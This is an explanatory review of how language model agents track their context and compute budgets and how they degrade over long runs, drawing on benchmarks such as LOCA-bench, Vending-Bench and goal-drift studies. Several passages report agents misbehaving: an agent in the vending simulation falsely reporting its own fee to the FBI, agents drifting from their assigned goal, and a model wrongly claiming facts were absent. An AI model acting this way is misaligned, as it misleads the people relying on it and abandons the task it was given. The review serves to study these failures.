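# Do language model agents know when their context or compute budget is running out?

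## What limits does an agent run under, and what would it mean to know them?

A language model agent is a language model that uses tools to work through a task. It runs commands, searches the web or edits files, then reads the results and decides what to do next. A run is one attempt at a task, from the first instruction to the end. Every run uses tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes, each roughly a short word or part of one), tool calls, time and money. Operators usually cap some of these. The model is also limited by its context window, the largest number of tokens it can take into account at once, including its own output.

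An agent that can tell it is close to a limit could drop a side task or submit what it has, rather than risk hitting the limit halfway through a repair with nothing submitted. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines budget awareness as the ability to estimate, in the middle of a run, how much budget remains and whether the task can still be finished. This definition combines several abilities, and in practice an agent can have some without the others.

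### The agent loop

A language model by itself only takes in text and produces text. A program around it, called the harness, makes it an agent. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model a prompt containing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model writes reasoning and then either a final answer or a request to use a tool, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model produces a tool request, the harness runs the tool, adds the request and its output to the end of the prompt, and sends the whole prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model replies without a tool request.

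*How the agent loop works*, from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, gives a small example. A user asks for a fix to some failing tests. The model runs the test suite and gets three failures. It reads two files, edits one and reruns the tests, which pass. Then it writes a sentence saying so, and the loop ends. A cap of two tool-using turns would have stopped the run just before the edit.

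Each request in Codex is self-contained, so the model carries no memory from one call to the next. Anything an agent knows about its run must be stated in its context or inferred from it.

Most of that text never appears on the user's screen. Anthropic's *Explore the context window* simulates a session in which about 7,850 tokens of instructions, notes and tool listings load before the user types a 45-token request. Reading the main source file then adds 2,400 tokens, and the output of one test run adds 1,200.

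### Ten steps in round numbers

Suppose a run starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions. At each step, the model writes 500 tokens, consisting of its reasoning and a tool call, and the tool returns 1,500 tokens. The context grows by 2,000 tokens per step, and the model receives all of it as input each time.

| Step | Tokens sent to the model at this step | Total sent so far | Total written by the model so far |
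|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 500 |
| 2 | 12,000 | 22,000 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 18,000 | 70,000 | 2,500 |
| 10 | 28,000 | 190,000 | 5,000 |

After ten steps the context holds 30,000 tokens, but the harness has sent 190,000 in total. In general, if the starting context is S and each step adds g, then n steps send nS + g × n(n − 1)/2 tokens. The second term grows with the square of n. After 100 steps, the model would have written 50,000 tokens, ten times as many as after ten steps, while the harness would have sent 10.9 million, about 57 times as many. A window of 200,000 tokens would have filled at step 95.

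Providers reduce the computation by caching, which reuses earlier results for the unchanged part of the prompt. Bolin notes that with cache hits, the computation needed to run the model grows linearly instead of quadratically. But caching doesn't free any room in the context window, because cached tokens still occupy it, as Anthropic's *Context windows* points out.

The number of tokens a run has used therefore depends on which tokens are counted. If only the model's own writing counts, the ten-step run used 5,000. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) uses this rule in a prompt, which tells the agent that the environment's replies don't count. Anthropic's task budgets, which give Claude a token target for a whole job, also count tool results, but each only once, so the total is 20,000. Inspect, a model-testing framework from the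 UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), counts everything by default, according to UK AISI's *Setting Limits*, which brings the total to 195,000. A budget of 100,000 tokens would run out during the seventh step under Inspect's default, but only a twentieth of it would be used after all ten steps if output alone counted. An agent that knows its budget is 100,000 tokens also needs to know which tokens count to judge how much of it is left.

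### What happens at each limit

The context window is the one limit no operator can switch off. Newer Claude models have a window of one million tokens, and many older ones have 200,000. If the input alone is too long, Anthropic's API (the interface through which a harness sends requests to the model) returns an error. If the input fits but the reply reaches the end of the window, recent models stop there, and the API returns the partial reply and the reason it stopped. To avoid both outcomes, Codex and Anthropic's agent software compact the conversation as it nears the limit, replacing earlier text with a summary so the run can continue. According to Anthropic's guide to its error messages, when the input plus the space reserved for the reply would exceed the window, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, first retries with less space reserved, and compacts if that cannot work.

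A separate cap limits the output of each request, up to 128,000 tokens on the Claude models with the largest context window. Output that reaches the cap stops immediately, even in mid-sentence. It can also stop inside a tool call, leaving an incomplete command that the harness cannot run. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* recommends repeating the request with a higher cap.

The remaining limits cover a whole run, and their effects depend on the harness. When a test in Inspect reaches its token limit, the run ends early and the scorer grades whatever exists, nearly always as incorrect. Inspect's turn limit counts calls to the model, while its message limit also counts tool results, so a 30-message limit allows about 15 turns if every turn uses a tool. In Anthropic's agent software, a run that hits the turn limit returns an error and no final answer, although the operator can resume the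 session later.

Harnesses also differ in how they treat unfinished work. *Steer, Don't Solve* (2026) gives its coding agents 150 steps, and anything not submitted by then is lost. *SWE-agent* (2024), an earlier coding harness, submits the changes made so far when a run has spent its $4, typically between turns 30 and 40. A half-tested patch that would score zero under the first rule might pass under the second, so results on how badly agents handle their limits partly reflect this choice.

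Reaching a limit on tool calls doesn't always end an agent's run. Anthropic's API runs some tools, such as web search, on its own servers, in a loop of at most ten rounds per request by default. When the loop reaches that limit, the API returns the reply marked as paused, and the harness sends it back so the model can continue.

Time limits are cruder, because a command that hangs can use up an hour while the model writes nothing. Inspect therefore offers two time limits, one on total elapsed time and one that excludes waiting, such as for a busy model server. Docker's *Budget* lets an operator cap money, tokens and working time together, and the run stops with a message naming the limit it reached.

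A run that reaches its money cap may fail or just pause. Avilla (2026), in *Budgets*, gave an agent ten cents to write a market survey. It stopped after eleven tool calls, while still gathering sources. It had spent twelve cents, because the platform checks the total between requests and lets the request that exceeds the cap finish. Avilla raised the cap to $5, and the agent picked up where it had stopped and finished at $1.83. That was more than fifteen times the original allowance, so careful pacing could not have produced the same survey for ten cents.

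### Enforced or advisory, silent or disclosed

The harness or the API enforces every limit described so far, whatever the agent believes. An agent is told about an advisory budget and should keep to it, but nothing stops the agent from exceeding it. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes its feature as "a soft hint, not a hard cap". Claude may exceed the budget if stopping mid-action would do more damage than finishing the action. Anthropic tells developers who need an enforced limit to set the per-request output cap as well.

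An agent may or may not be told about an enforced cap. If it isn't, the first sign of the cap is the end of the run. Agents often aren't told how much of their context window remains. Anthropic's API automatically reports the remaining space to only two models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, both from older generations. Other Claude models don't get a count unless the harness adds one. In *CodeClash* (2025), a benchmark in which coding agents compete over several rounds, the caps are disclosed. Every tool result ends with a line giving the step number, the limit of 30 steps, the dollars spent and the limit of $1.

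An agent's budget can be a silent cap, which is enforced but not disclosed; a disclosed cap, which is enforced and disclosed; or an advisory budget, which is disclosed but not enforced. Runs with no limit serve as the baseline. If agents spend less under a disclosed cap, they may be responding to the number, or the harness may have stopped them. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (2026) varies enforcement and disclosure separately to distinguish these explanations.

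### Four things that "knowing" can mean

In notation close to that of Lin and colleagues, let B be the whole budget for a run, C the amount used so far and R the amount the rest of the task will take. The agent can finish within budget if R is no larger than B − C.

An agent knows a limit in the weakest sense when the harness writes B and C, or the difference between them, into the text that the model reads. This doesn't show that the model uses the information. The agents in *CodeClash* had both numbers after every step, yet some models often ran through all 30 steps. The count of exhausted runs doesn't show whether those models were putting the full allowance to good use or ignoring the numbers.

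Tracking use unaided means estimating C when the input has no line reporting it. How feasible this is depends on the resource. For the context window, the model has to estimate the length of the text it is reading. For total tokens under Inspect's default meter, it would have to add up the length of the context at every past step, which comes to 190,000 tokens in the example, though only 30,000 are in view. For money it would also need prices and cache discounts, and for time it would need a clock. Even perfect tracking gives only C, so an agent that isn't told its cap can't work out B from its own usage.

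Forecasting means estimating R, which depends on work the agent hasn't done yet. An agent may know exactly how much it has used and still have no idea whether a bug needs two more edits or twenty. Lin and colleagues tested this by recording complete runs, replaying them to the same model up to each step with a summary of the usage so far, and asking for a range for the remaining usage. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software issues, the best of five models, GPT-5.2 Instant, gave a range containing the true figure 44% of the time, counting only runs that went on to succeed. Claude Opus 4.7 solved the most issues of the five, but its range contained the true figure 30% of the time. All five models were given their usage so far, so their errors came from forecasting what remained.

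An agent can also change course, which means doing something different because B − C is small or because R looks too big for it. Ramp's *Coding agents ignore their own budgets* describes a test in which coding agents had 50,000 tokens each, with a live counter in the prompt and a warning that going over would fail the task. The agents never mentioned the budget in more than 14,000 messages. They could have heeded it without mentioning it, but success rates, average token use and numbers of turns did not meaningfully change either. Ramp sells spending controls to businesses, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion that control must sit outside the agent. Some evidence points the other way. In *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) added a running count of commands to their harness because agents without it tended to use the entire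 allowance exploring and submit nothing. That is a remark about their set-up and not a controlled comparison, but it suggests that a bare count can sometimes be enough.

An agent can also change course without a forecast. *Steer, Don't Solve* uses a second model, a critic, to advise the coding agent as it works. Once a run passes step 100 of 150, the harness adds the step count to the critic's prompt, with an instruction to favour submission if the changes already address the issue or the agent seems stuck in a loop. Neither model estimates R, and the coding agent only has to follow the critic's advice.

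## Do agents get worse as the context fills and the run gets longer?

Agents usually get worse over a long run, although newer models decline less in some tests. The cause is often hard to identify because three things change at once: the context holds more text, the agent has taken more steps, and less room remains before a limit. In the ten-step example above, all three changed at every step. If the agent had made a mistake at its tenth step, we couldn't have told from that run alone which change caused it.

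Each cause calls for a different remedy. If the amount of text itself makes an agent's work worse, the decline will start long before the agent nears any limit, and a counter of remaining tokens won't prevent it. If errors accumulate from step to step, the agent needs checks along the way. An agent's knowledge of its limit matters here only if being close to the limit changes how it behaves.

To separate the effects of context length, number of steps and closeness to the limit, experimenters have to vary one while holding the others constant. Padding a prompt with irrelevant text adds length without adding steps, and the limit remains distant if the prompt stays far below the window size. Capping the context while the run continues adds steps while keeping the length constant. Giving a model the same text with a different window size changes only how close it is to the limit.

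### The same question in a longer prompt

Context rot is the fall in a model's accuracy and recall as its context gets longer. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) reports tests of 18 models. Chroma has a commercial interest in the subject because it builds retrieval tools, which pick out relevant text so that a model needn't read everything.

Chroma's main test hides one sentence in a long document and asks about it. The sentence might be a writing tip from a college classmate, placed among essays, with a question asking for the best writing advice the author got from a classmate. Chroma kept the sentence and question fixed and tried eight document lengths, with the sentence in eleven positions. Accuracy fell as the documents grew, and it fell faster when the question's wording was less similar to the hidden sentence, even though the better models could easily match the two in a short document.

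The kind of filler also mattered. Adding one misleading sentence, such as a tip from a college professor, lowered accuracy, and adding four lowered it further. Oddly, the models did better when Chroma shuffled the document's sentences into random order. These tests therefore show that longer documents are harder to search, but they don't quite establish that length alone lowers accuracy.

A second test used 306 questions about a user's past chats. The models received either the whole history, about 113,000 tokens, or only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did better with the short version. The gap was widest for the Claude models, mostly because they declined to answer when unsure. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, replied that the chat history didn't contain two dates that were in it.

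Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, went further in removing the search problem. They took short problems that models usually solve, put the facts at the start of the prompt and the question at the end, and inserted filler between them. They separately checked whether the model could recite the problem word for word. In 30,000-token prompts with essays as filler, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly, as many as in short prompts. Its accuracy on these problems still dropped by 24.2%.

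They then replaced the filler essays with blank spaces, and performance still fell, though by less. Next they masked the filler so that the model's attention mechanism, which lets it draw on earlier tokens, couldn't reach it. The model could now use the same text as in the short version, and only the distance between the facts and the question had changed. With 30,000 masked tokens, Llama's accuracy at adding three numbers from a list of fifty fell from 97% to 47%. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it fell from 86% to 67%.

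The distance between the facts and the question didn't fully explain the drop either. When Du and colleagues put the blank spaces before the facts, so that the facts and question were side by side, accuracy still dropped by up to 20% for Llama and 17% for Mistral 7B, another small model.

This is the clearest evidence that length alone can hurt performance. Each problem takes one reply, so no steps accumulate. Being close to the context limit can't explain Llama's results, because its window holds 128,000 tokens and the longest prompts filled less than a quarter of it. Mistral's window holds only 32,000 tokens, so its longest prompts did come close to the limit, but Mistral was already losing accuracy with 3,750 masked tokens.

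Accuracy fell much less in the larger commercial models of the time. With 30,000 blank spaces, GPT-4o lost 7 points on GSM8K and 1 point on the multiple-choice problems, and still got every sum right. Gemini 2.0 improved by 6 points on GSM8K. The effect is real, but its size in one model doesn't reliably predict its size in another.

Du and colleagues also tried a simple fix in which the model recites the relevant facts, then solves the problem in a new, short prompt containing only what it recited. On GSM8K problems with about 26,000 tokens of essay filler, this raised Mistral's accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7%. The fix works only if the model can find those facts, which is much easier in a math problem padded with essays than in an agent's run.

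### Agents in a growing environment

Agents usually have to search for the facts they need, and every search adds text to the context. *LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) has fifteen office tasks in which the amount of material can grow while the instructions stay the same. In one, the agent compiles a timetable of final exams from a course website and an email inbox. Adding courses, announcements and irrelevant emails raises the length of the full material from 8,000 tokens to as many as 256,000. The paper tests 75 versions of the tasks at each of seven sizes.

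The table gives the percentage of tasks that three models completed.

| Model | Context window | 8K | 32K | 64K | 128K | 256K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 200K | 96.0 | 84.0 | 65.3 | 34.0 | 14.7 |
| GPT-5.2 (medium) | 400K | 72.0 | 60.0 | 52.0 | 38.7 | 21.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1,050K | 64.0 | 40.0 | 36.0 | 21.3 | 17.3 |

Gemini 3 Flash's results are the most useful for telling the causes apart. At the 128K setting, its runs averaged 101,000 tokens, about a tenth of its window, yet it failed almost four tasks in five, so running short of room can't be the reason. Claude's results are harder to interpret because its runs at that setting averaged 433,000 tokens, more than twice its window, and the harness dropped the oldest text whenever the context overflowed. Some of Claude's failures may be due to the loss of that text.

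The failures often looked like carelessness. One agent had to find all the products in a shop that met certain criteria. It fetched the first 100 of more than 200 products, found no match and stopped. Another read a machine's vibration value as 1.61 and later wrote it down as 2.46. A third ignored an instruction to keep a file's column names. Once the environment passed 96,000 tokens, most models stopped increasing their tool calls as it grew, so they examined a shrinking share of it.

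Still, *LOCA-bench* doesn't isolate length as strictly as Du and colleagues do. A timetable for thirty courses has more entries to get right than one for five, even if the instructions are identical. Tool calls also increase with the size of the environment, at least up to 96,000 tokens. So as the agent reads more, it also has more work to do and more chances to make a mistake.

As one remedy, Zeng and colleagues let the model write a script that calls the tools and returns only the final result, which keeps the intermediate output out of the context. GPT-5.2's score at 128K rose from 38.7% to 49.3%, and its average run shrank from 141,000 tokens to 102,000. The score of DeepSeek V3.2, an open model, rose from 10.7% to 24.0%. Having less text in the context probably helped, but a script that loops through every page of a catalogue also won't stop after the first hundred products, as a model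 might. For GPT-5.2, deleting old tool results raised the score only to 40.0%, and replacing the history with a summary lowered it to 36.0%.

### How small errors add up

A task with more steps offers more chances to fail, even if the agent never gets any worse. Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, that each step is independent of the others, and that a single mistake ruins the task. Its chance of completing n steps is then p multiplied by itself n times, or pⁿ. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around to find the number of steps H at which the chance of success falls to some level s:

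H = ln(s) / ln(p)

An agent that is 99% accurate at each step has an even chance of success (s = 0.5) on a task of ln(0.5) / ln(0.99) ≈ 69 steps.

| Accuracy at each step | Chance of 100 steps without a mistake | Steps until success is less likely than not |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 7 |
| 99% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 6,932 |

An agent that makes a tenth as many errors per step can complete tasks about ten times as long. Improving per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% would look trivial on a single-step test, but it takes a hundred-step job from usually failing to usually succeeding.

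Real agents break both assumptions. They can repair mistakes. For example, a coding agent that reruns its tests will catch some of its own bugs. If it caught half of them without taking extra steps, a 1% error rate would effectively be 0.5%, and the 69 steps would become 139. The error rate may also change during the run, which Sinha and colleagues set out to measure.

The task needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model gets a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn it receives one word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But even for the best of them, Qwen3 32B, the chance of having made no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 turns. A model with a constant 99% accuracy at each turn would take 69 turns to fall that far. Qwen3 32B got there sooner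 because its accuracy at each turn declined as the run went on.

This could be context rot, since every turn adds text, or the model could be reacting to its own earlier mistakes. To find out which, the experimenters replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones in the same format and chose what share of them was wrong. Two runs could then reach turn 100 with equally long histories, one with no errors and one full of them.

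Both explanations were partly right. Even when the history contained no errors, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start. But accuracy dropped further as the share of past errors rose, an effect that Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. Language models learn to continue the patterns in a text, so a history full of wrong sums makes another wrong sum more likely. A long context and many turns did little harm to very large models such as DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, which were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct but still got worse when it contained errors.

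Models that reason before answering did not have this problem. With thinking switched on, the Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of only wrong answers as after a correct one. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for getting tasks right, may weaken its tendency to continue whatever came before. The set-up also removed the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model worked out each turn afresh, without referring back to its old answers in its reasoning. Agents can't ignore their history as easily, because their later steps usually depend on earlier ones.

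More realistic tasks show weaker signs of the same effect. Sinha and colleagues reviewed published records of failed agent runs and judged that self-conditioning resembled what happened in about 20% of the failures on GAIA, a test of general assistants, 33% on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 48% on ALFWorld, a simulated household. A reader of these records can't always tell whether an agent that repeats a bad search ten times is copying itself or just has no better idea.

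If agents get worse because old errors stay in the context, dropping old turns should help. It did in the running-total task, where Gemma 3 12B stayed accurate for longer when its context held only the most recent turns. But dropping turns does less harm there than in most tasks, because the only earlier information the model needs is the latest total.

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) points the other way. It compares agents on tasks of 2 to 32 dependent steps, with the history left alone, padded with extra text or compressed. Agents did best with the unaltered history at every task length. Padding lowered success at every length but didn't make it fall faster as steps were added. Compression did make it fall faster. Each doubling of the number of steps cut the odds of success by about a third with the unaltered or padded history, and by half with the compressed one. This suggests that later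 steps needed information the compression had removed.

The paper attributes the decline to step count, not context length. That is a fair explanation of why longer tasks fail more often, but it doesn't show that agents make more errors per step as a run goes on. A 32-step task has sixteen times as many chances for error as a 2-step task, but on the paper's slope for the natural history, its odds of failure are only about six times as high. If agents made errors at a constant rate and never repaired them, the decline would be steeper. The figures don't prove that the error rate stayed constant either, because they pool many tasks, and a mixture of easy and hard ones can flatten such a curve.

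More steps need not lower accuracy if the agent handles its history well. *AgentFold* (2025) presents a web-search agent that condenses its own notes as it works and can reduce a failed line of inquiry to a short summary. Its accuracy kept rising as its turn limit rose to 256, and in a run with up to 500 turns, its context mostly stayed below 20,000 tokens. An agent built on a different model, GLM-4.5, kept its whole history and stopped improving after 64 turns, when its context filled up. The two agents differ in more than how they handle history, so this comparison doesn't show how much the condensing contributed.

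### Breakdowns at the vending machine

Some failures over long runs are much stranger than arithmetic errors. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) had language models run a simulated vending machine. The agent starts with $500, pays $2 a day to operate the machine, emails suppliers, sets prices and directs a second agent that restocks the shelves. Each part of the job is easy. A run lasts up to 2,000 messages and uses about 25 million tokens, and most models got five runs.

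Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, ending with an average of $2,218 in cash and stock. One person who played for five hours reached $844. But Sonnet's worst run sold nothing. It first assumed an order had arrived before it had, and the restocking failed. It then declared the business closed, discovered that the $2 fee was still being charged and reported the charge to the FBI as a cybercrime. In its worst run, o3-mini began describing its tool calls in ordinary sentences instead of making them, and continued for about 1,300 messages.

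The breakdowns often began when an agent tried to restock on the morning of the delivery date in a supplier's email, before the goods arrived later that day. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem. Instead the agents kept reasoning from their false belief about the delivery. This looks much like self-conditioning, although nobody tested that by rewriting the histories. Agents rarely recovered. In one exception, Gemini 2.0 Flash announced at message 245 that its business had failed, and only around message 1,081 did it notice from the date of an old email that its goods had arrived. It then went back to selling.

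The design of *Vending-Bench* helps to separate length from steps, because the agent sees only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history. Once that memory is full, the context stops growing while the run continues. Backlund and Petersson compared the day on which the memory filled with the day on which sales stopped for good. These are averages for each model:

| Model | Memory full (day) | Sales stop (day) | Difference |
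|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51 | 102 | +51 |
| o3-mini | 52 | 86 | +34 |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 65 | +15 |
| GPT-4o mini | 57 | 71 | +14 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9 | 15 | +6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47 | 50 | +3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33 | 35 | +2 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 32 | 8 | −24 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 111 | 25 | −86 |

Sonnet and o3-mini kept selling for weeks after their contexts had stopped growing, so context growth can't have triggered their breakdowns. Backlund and Petersson also report a correlation of only 0.167 between the date the context stopped growing and the date sales stopped, and conclude that a growing input can't be the only explanation.

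The correlation is weaker support than it seems, because it is based on nine averages and depends heavily on one of them. Without Gemini 2.0 Pro, it rises to about 0.81. That model's average and worst results are identical to the cent, which suggests that its row describes a single run. Even a high correlation wouldn't show that a full memory makes agents stop selling, because an agent that uses fewer messages per day will reach both dates later. Still, three of the Gemini models stopped selling, on average, within a week of their memory filling. Once the memory is full, each new message pushes out an old one, so forgetting is a plausible cause for these models.

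These results don't show what happens near the limit of the context window, because the models could accept between 100,000 and 2 million tokens but were given at most 30,000 at a time in the main runs. Backlund and Petersson also tested GPT-4o mini with memories of 10,000 and 60,000 tokens. It did worse with larger memories, which fits with context rot, but results varied so much between runs that five runs at each size are too few to be sure.

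The benchmark has several successors. In *Vending-Bench 2*, the business runs for a simulated year and has to deal with dishonest suppliers and delayed deliveries. The headline score is an average of five runs per model, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page. Other successors are set in supermarkets and online shops. A final balance can't show when or why a run went wrong. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer benchmark in this line, criticizes final outcomes for the same reason and examines how performance changes over time.

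### Losing sight of the goal

An agent can also carry out every step competently while pursuing the wrong goal. *Technical Report* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) tested for this problem, known as goal drift, by putting four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. In the hardest version, the agent's real goal is to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in, but it must first pursue profit until the fund reaches a set size. The agent then has to notice that the fund has reached that size, start buying low-emission stocks and sell the others. Meanwhile, emails from colleagues and clients urge it to keep pursuing profit.

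A drift score from 0 to 1 measures how far an agent departs from its behavior in a run without the profit-seeking detour. An agent that puts 80% of its money into low-emission stocks without the detour and 60% after it scores 0.2. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, even after 64 trading quarters and more than 90,000 tokens of profit-seeking. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters. All the models drifted more after a longer detour, and they were worse at selling their old stocks than at buying the right new ones.

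A longer detour means both more text and more examples of the agent chasing profit. Arike and colleagues separated the two by replacing the whole detour with a single message that repeated one token to the same length. Drift fell sharply on almost every measure. Tens of thousands of meaningless tokens hardly distracted the agents from their goal, unlike the same amount of their own contrary behaviour.

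Arike and colleagues suspected that the agents were copying the pattern of their earlier actions. To test this, they kept the incoming messages but replaced the agents' replies with gibberish. Drift rose with the number of gibberish replies, but they call this result only suggestive because most of the correlations weren't statistically significant. Also, an agent that copies gibberish can't place trades, so it gets a high drift score without having adopted a different goal.

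Newer models pass the simpler version of this test. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) ran it on models including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. The agents had to maximise profit for 30 steps while messages pressed them to care about emissions. Only GPT-4o mini, included for comparison, drifted. Drift in the other models stayed at zero apart from small fluctuations.

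But the same models were vulnerable to drift inherited from another model. Qwen3-235B and the non-thinking version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction when they took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already strayed for 30 steps. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini with thinking usually identified the right goal but had trouble acting on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini recovered consistently. In the version with a 32-step detour, also by GPT-4o mini, only GPT-5.1 reliably returned to zero drift within ten steps. The others invested new money correctly but kept the old stocks.

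A model's own history could also mislead it. Menon and colleagues let each model pursue profit for 15 steps, then changed the goal in its instructions to cutting emissions. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking off consistently kept pursuing the old goal. With thinking on, Claude usually switched, as the GPT and Gemini models did. As with the running totals, reasoning before acting seems to make models less influenced by their history. Some apparent drift was confusion about the instructions. GPT-5 mini recovered consistently only when its prompt explicitly stated that the budget included stocks it already held.

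The models in this study date from 2025 or earlier, so we can't tell from its results how today's best models would do. A useful test would need to give models a history full of the wrong behaviour, which still revealed differences between the models in this study, whereas thirty steps of outside pressure no longer did.

### The missing experiment on nearness

The experiments with padded prompts and rewritten histories can't show whether agents get worse because a limit is close. Testing that requires changing the limit while keeping the text the same.

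Suppose an experimenter saves a coding run at 150,000 tokens and has the same model continue it many times. The prompt gives the context window as 160,000 tokens for one group of continuations and one million for a second. For a third group, which serves as a baseline, it doesn't mention the window. The real window is one million tokens throughout, and the harness never deletes or summarises anything. If the first group explores less, submits earlier or makes more mistakes than the second, the stated limit must be the cause, because both groups share the same history and the same number of past steps.

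Changing the real context window would answer a different question. The model can't see a limit it hasn't been told about, although it may have learned in training roughly how large its window usually is. If the text stays the same, a smaller window should make no difference until the harness removes text or a reply runs out of room. Any drop in performance then would come from the missing text or the cut-off reply, regardless of what the agent knew about its limit.

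None of the studies above makes either comparison. *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) comes fairly close to the second. It tests Qwen3.6 on the same 169 coding tasks with three real context windows, from 20,480 to 262,144 tokens, and 480 seconds per task. With the standard harness, scores were higher at larger windows. But a smaller window also limits how much of its work an agent can keep in view, so the agent did not see the same text at each window size. The runs at each size also took place at different times, so, as the paper warns, the effect of window size can't be cleanly isolated.

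*LOCA-bench* shows that performance can fall steeply long before the context window is nearly full, since Gemini 3 Flash failed most of the benchmark's tasks with nine tenths of its window free. *Lost in Context* (2026) hints that being close to the limit could still make performance worse. On puzzles such as finding the shortest path through a network, models gave shorter and less accurate answers when their reasoning showed context anxiety, the habit of cutting work short because they believe the context is nearly full. This is a correlation, and harder puzzles could cause both the anxiety and the wrong answers.

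## How can an agent tell how much it has used?

An agent can adjust its decisions as it nears a limit only if it has some sign of how much it has used. Without a usage figure in its context, it has to estimate, and in most tests the estimates are too rough to plan with.

The exact count is available outside the model. Anthropic's API, for example, returns the number of tokens each request used along with the reply. That number goes to the harness, and the model receives it only if the harness copies it into the next prompt.

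### What the visible history leaves out

The most obvious clue is the length of the history. A transcript with forty tool results is usually longer than one with three, and a model could in principle add up the lengths of the parts. That would be enough to tell how full the context window is, but often not how much the agent has used over the whole run, because the harness or the API may have removed some of the text.

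Text an agent has written, including its reasoning, can disappear from its context. With Anthropic's older models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, the API by default removes the reasoning from earlier turns when the user sends a new message. The API keeps it for newer models. If 400 of the 500 tokens the model wrote at each step of the ten-step example were reasoning, 4,000 of its 5,000 tokens would be gone after a follow-up message, and a perfect count of its remaining text would give 1,000.

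Tool results can disappear from the context too. Anthropic's *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* describes a feature that clears old tool results as the context nears its limit. In a 100-turn web-search test, it reduced token use by 84%. Compaction removes even more. If a harness compacts the example's 30,000-token context to 12,000 tokens, 12,000 is the correct count for the window, but the agent can't tell from it that the harness has already sent 190,000 tokens.

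### Position and length inside the network

A model also gets some information about where each token sits in the text. Many current models use rotary position embeddings, which give the attention mechanism the distance between two tokens rather than each token's position from the start. In theory, such a model could tell whether a word comes 50th or 100th in the text only from its distances to other words.

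In practice, a model can tell how far into its context it is, and *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (2026) traces this information to two sources. One is the causal mask, which lets each token attend only to itself and the tokens before it. The attention weights on those tokens must add up to one, so they depend on how many tokens there are. The other is the activations passed from layer to layer, which vary with position and affect later attention.

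A simple case shows how the mask can reveal position. If a token spreads its attention evenly over everything up to and including itself, the first token in the text gets a weight of 1/100 at position 100 and 1/200 at position 200. A network that can read this weight can work out the position. But the differences shrink quickly, and between positions 100,000 and 100,100 the weight changes by only about 0.00000001. Attention in real models is far from even, so this example doesn't measure any model's precision, but it suggests why a position signal might become less precise as the context grows.

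Models can learn position even without position encodings. *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information* (2022) trained a probe, a small model that predicts a quantity from a network's internal activity, on such models. It found that their early layers pick up some notion of absolute position. The paper conjectures that causal attention lets the model estimate how many tokens it can attend to. In support of this, a model without a causal mask did significantly worse when it had no position encodings.

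Other probes have estimated the length of a model's own output. Moon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Length Representations in Large Language Models*, had models shorten sentences and trained a small network to predict how many tokens the model had written so far. The network explained up to 99% of the variation in that count for Llama 2 7B, using activity from the second layer's attention. Scaling a few of the units most closely tied to length made the summaries longer or shorter, so these units probably affect when the model stops. However, the summaries were single sentences, far shorter than an agent's run.

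A model can even track a small budget internally, such as the width of a line of text. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in text of a fixed width. The network adds up the lengths of the tokens on the current line (C in the earlier notation), compares the total with the line width (B) and uses the difference to decide whether to start a new line. The researchers confirmed this mechanism by intervening inside the network, and also found character sequences that disrupt the count. Text with regular line breaks is common enough to teach a model this skill, but nothing comparable in ordinary text would teach it to track 200,000 tokens.

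A model's internal activity also contains information about how much of its reply remains. In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on this activity to predict how many more tokens a model would write. On school mathematics problems answered by Llama 3.1 8B, always guessing the median gave an average error of 70 tokens. Estimating the total length once, at the end of the prompt, and counting down from there reduced the error to 44 tokens. A probe that made a new prediction from the model's activity at every token reduced it to 37.

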